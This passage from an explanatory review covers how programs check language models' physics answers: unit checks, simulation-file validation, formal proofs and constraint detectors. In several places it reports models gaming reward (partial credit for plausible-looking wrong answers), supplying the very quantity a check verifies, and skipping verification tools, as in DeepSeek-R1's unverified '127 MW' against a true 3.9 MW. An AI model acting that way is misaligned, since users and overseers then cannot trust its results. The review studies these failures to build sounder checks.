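Shan Yang's explanation is that partial credit mostly rewards wrong answers for looking like physics. For example, the invented column formula π²E/λ³ would earn full marks for its units. Yang, Liu and colleagues may have done better because their tests are specific to each problem and their reward also compares the stated laws with a reference. The two studies differ in other ways, so this is only a likely explanation.

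### Checks by ordinary programs

Programs can also check a trained model's work while someone is using it. The simplest check compares units, but even this requires some knowledge of the subject. Grays and sieverts, both units of radiation dose, reduce to joules per kilogram, but grays measure absorbed energy, while sieverts also account for biological harm. A check of dimensions alone would accept one in place of the other, so the grading program of *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, treats them as different quantities.

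*Reliability by Architecture* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes input files for physical simulations and ordinary programs check them. With documentation and sample files, the number of structurally valid files rose from 5 of 20 to 20 of 20. A valid structure does not guarantee correct physics, so the system also runs the physical checks that apply to the case and compares the file with the intended experiment. The researchers planted three faults, too few to estimate a success rate, and the model repaired each with one local change that passed the checks. It left sound files unchanged.

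A check is useful only if the model cannot get around it. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026) proposes that a model suggest designs and a program calculate whether each one obeys the relevant law. The paper warns against letting the model supply the quantity that the program is meant to verify. In the column problem, a model that could enter its own slenderness might enter 200 instead of 40. The program's calculation would then be correct, but it would approve a different column from the one in the problem.

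The model may also skip the check. *Grid-Mind* (2026) gave models access to programs that calculate how much power a point on an electricity network can take. DeepSeek-R1 answered "approximately 127 MW" without running them, when the verified limit was 3.9 MW. The researchers then added a scan of each reply for numbers that had not come from a calculation, and it found none in the prompts they tested. In *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026), the model Kimi had tools for checking formulas for material behaviour, and it used either all of them or none. It is therefore safer for the system to run the checks every time than to let the model decide.

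A dedicated check can work better than asking another language model to judge an answer. *Physics as the label for measuring and correcting materials reasoning* (2026) reports that a program trained to detect violations of physical constraints could do so on the kinds of data it had trained on, while a general model acting as judge could not. Models' confidence in their own answers was a worse guide than chance.

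Formal proof is the strictest automatic check, but it covers only what the formal statement contains. *FormalScience* (2026) translated 200 university physics examples into Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Lean's library lacked some of the mathematics that physicists use, so the translations sometimes changed the meaning, and the proofs verified the algebra instead of the full physical derivation. GPT-5.2's failed heat-shield proof would raise the same difficulty, because Lean would accept its change of coordinates. The error would show only if the statement to be proved included the condition at the body's surface.
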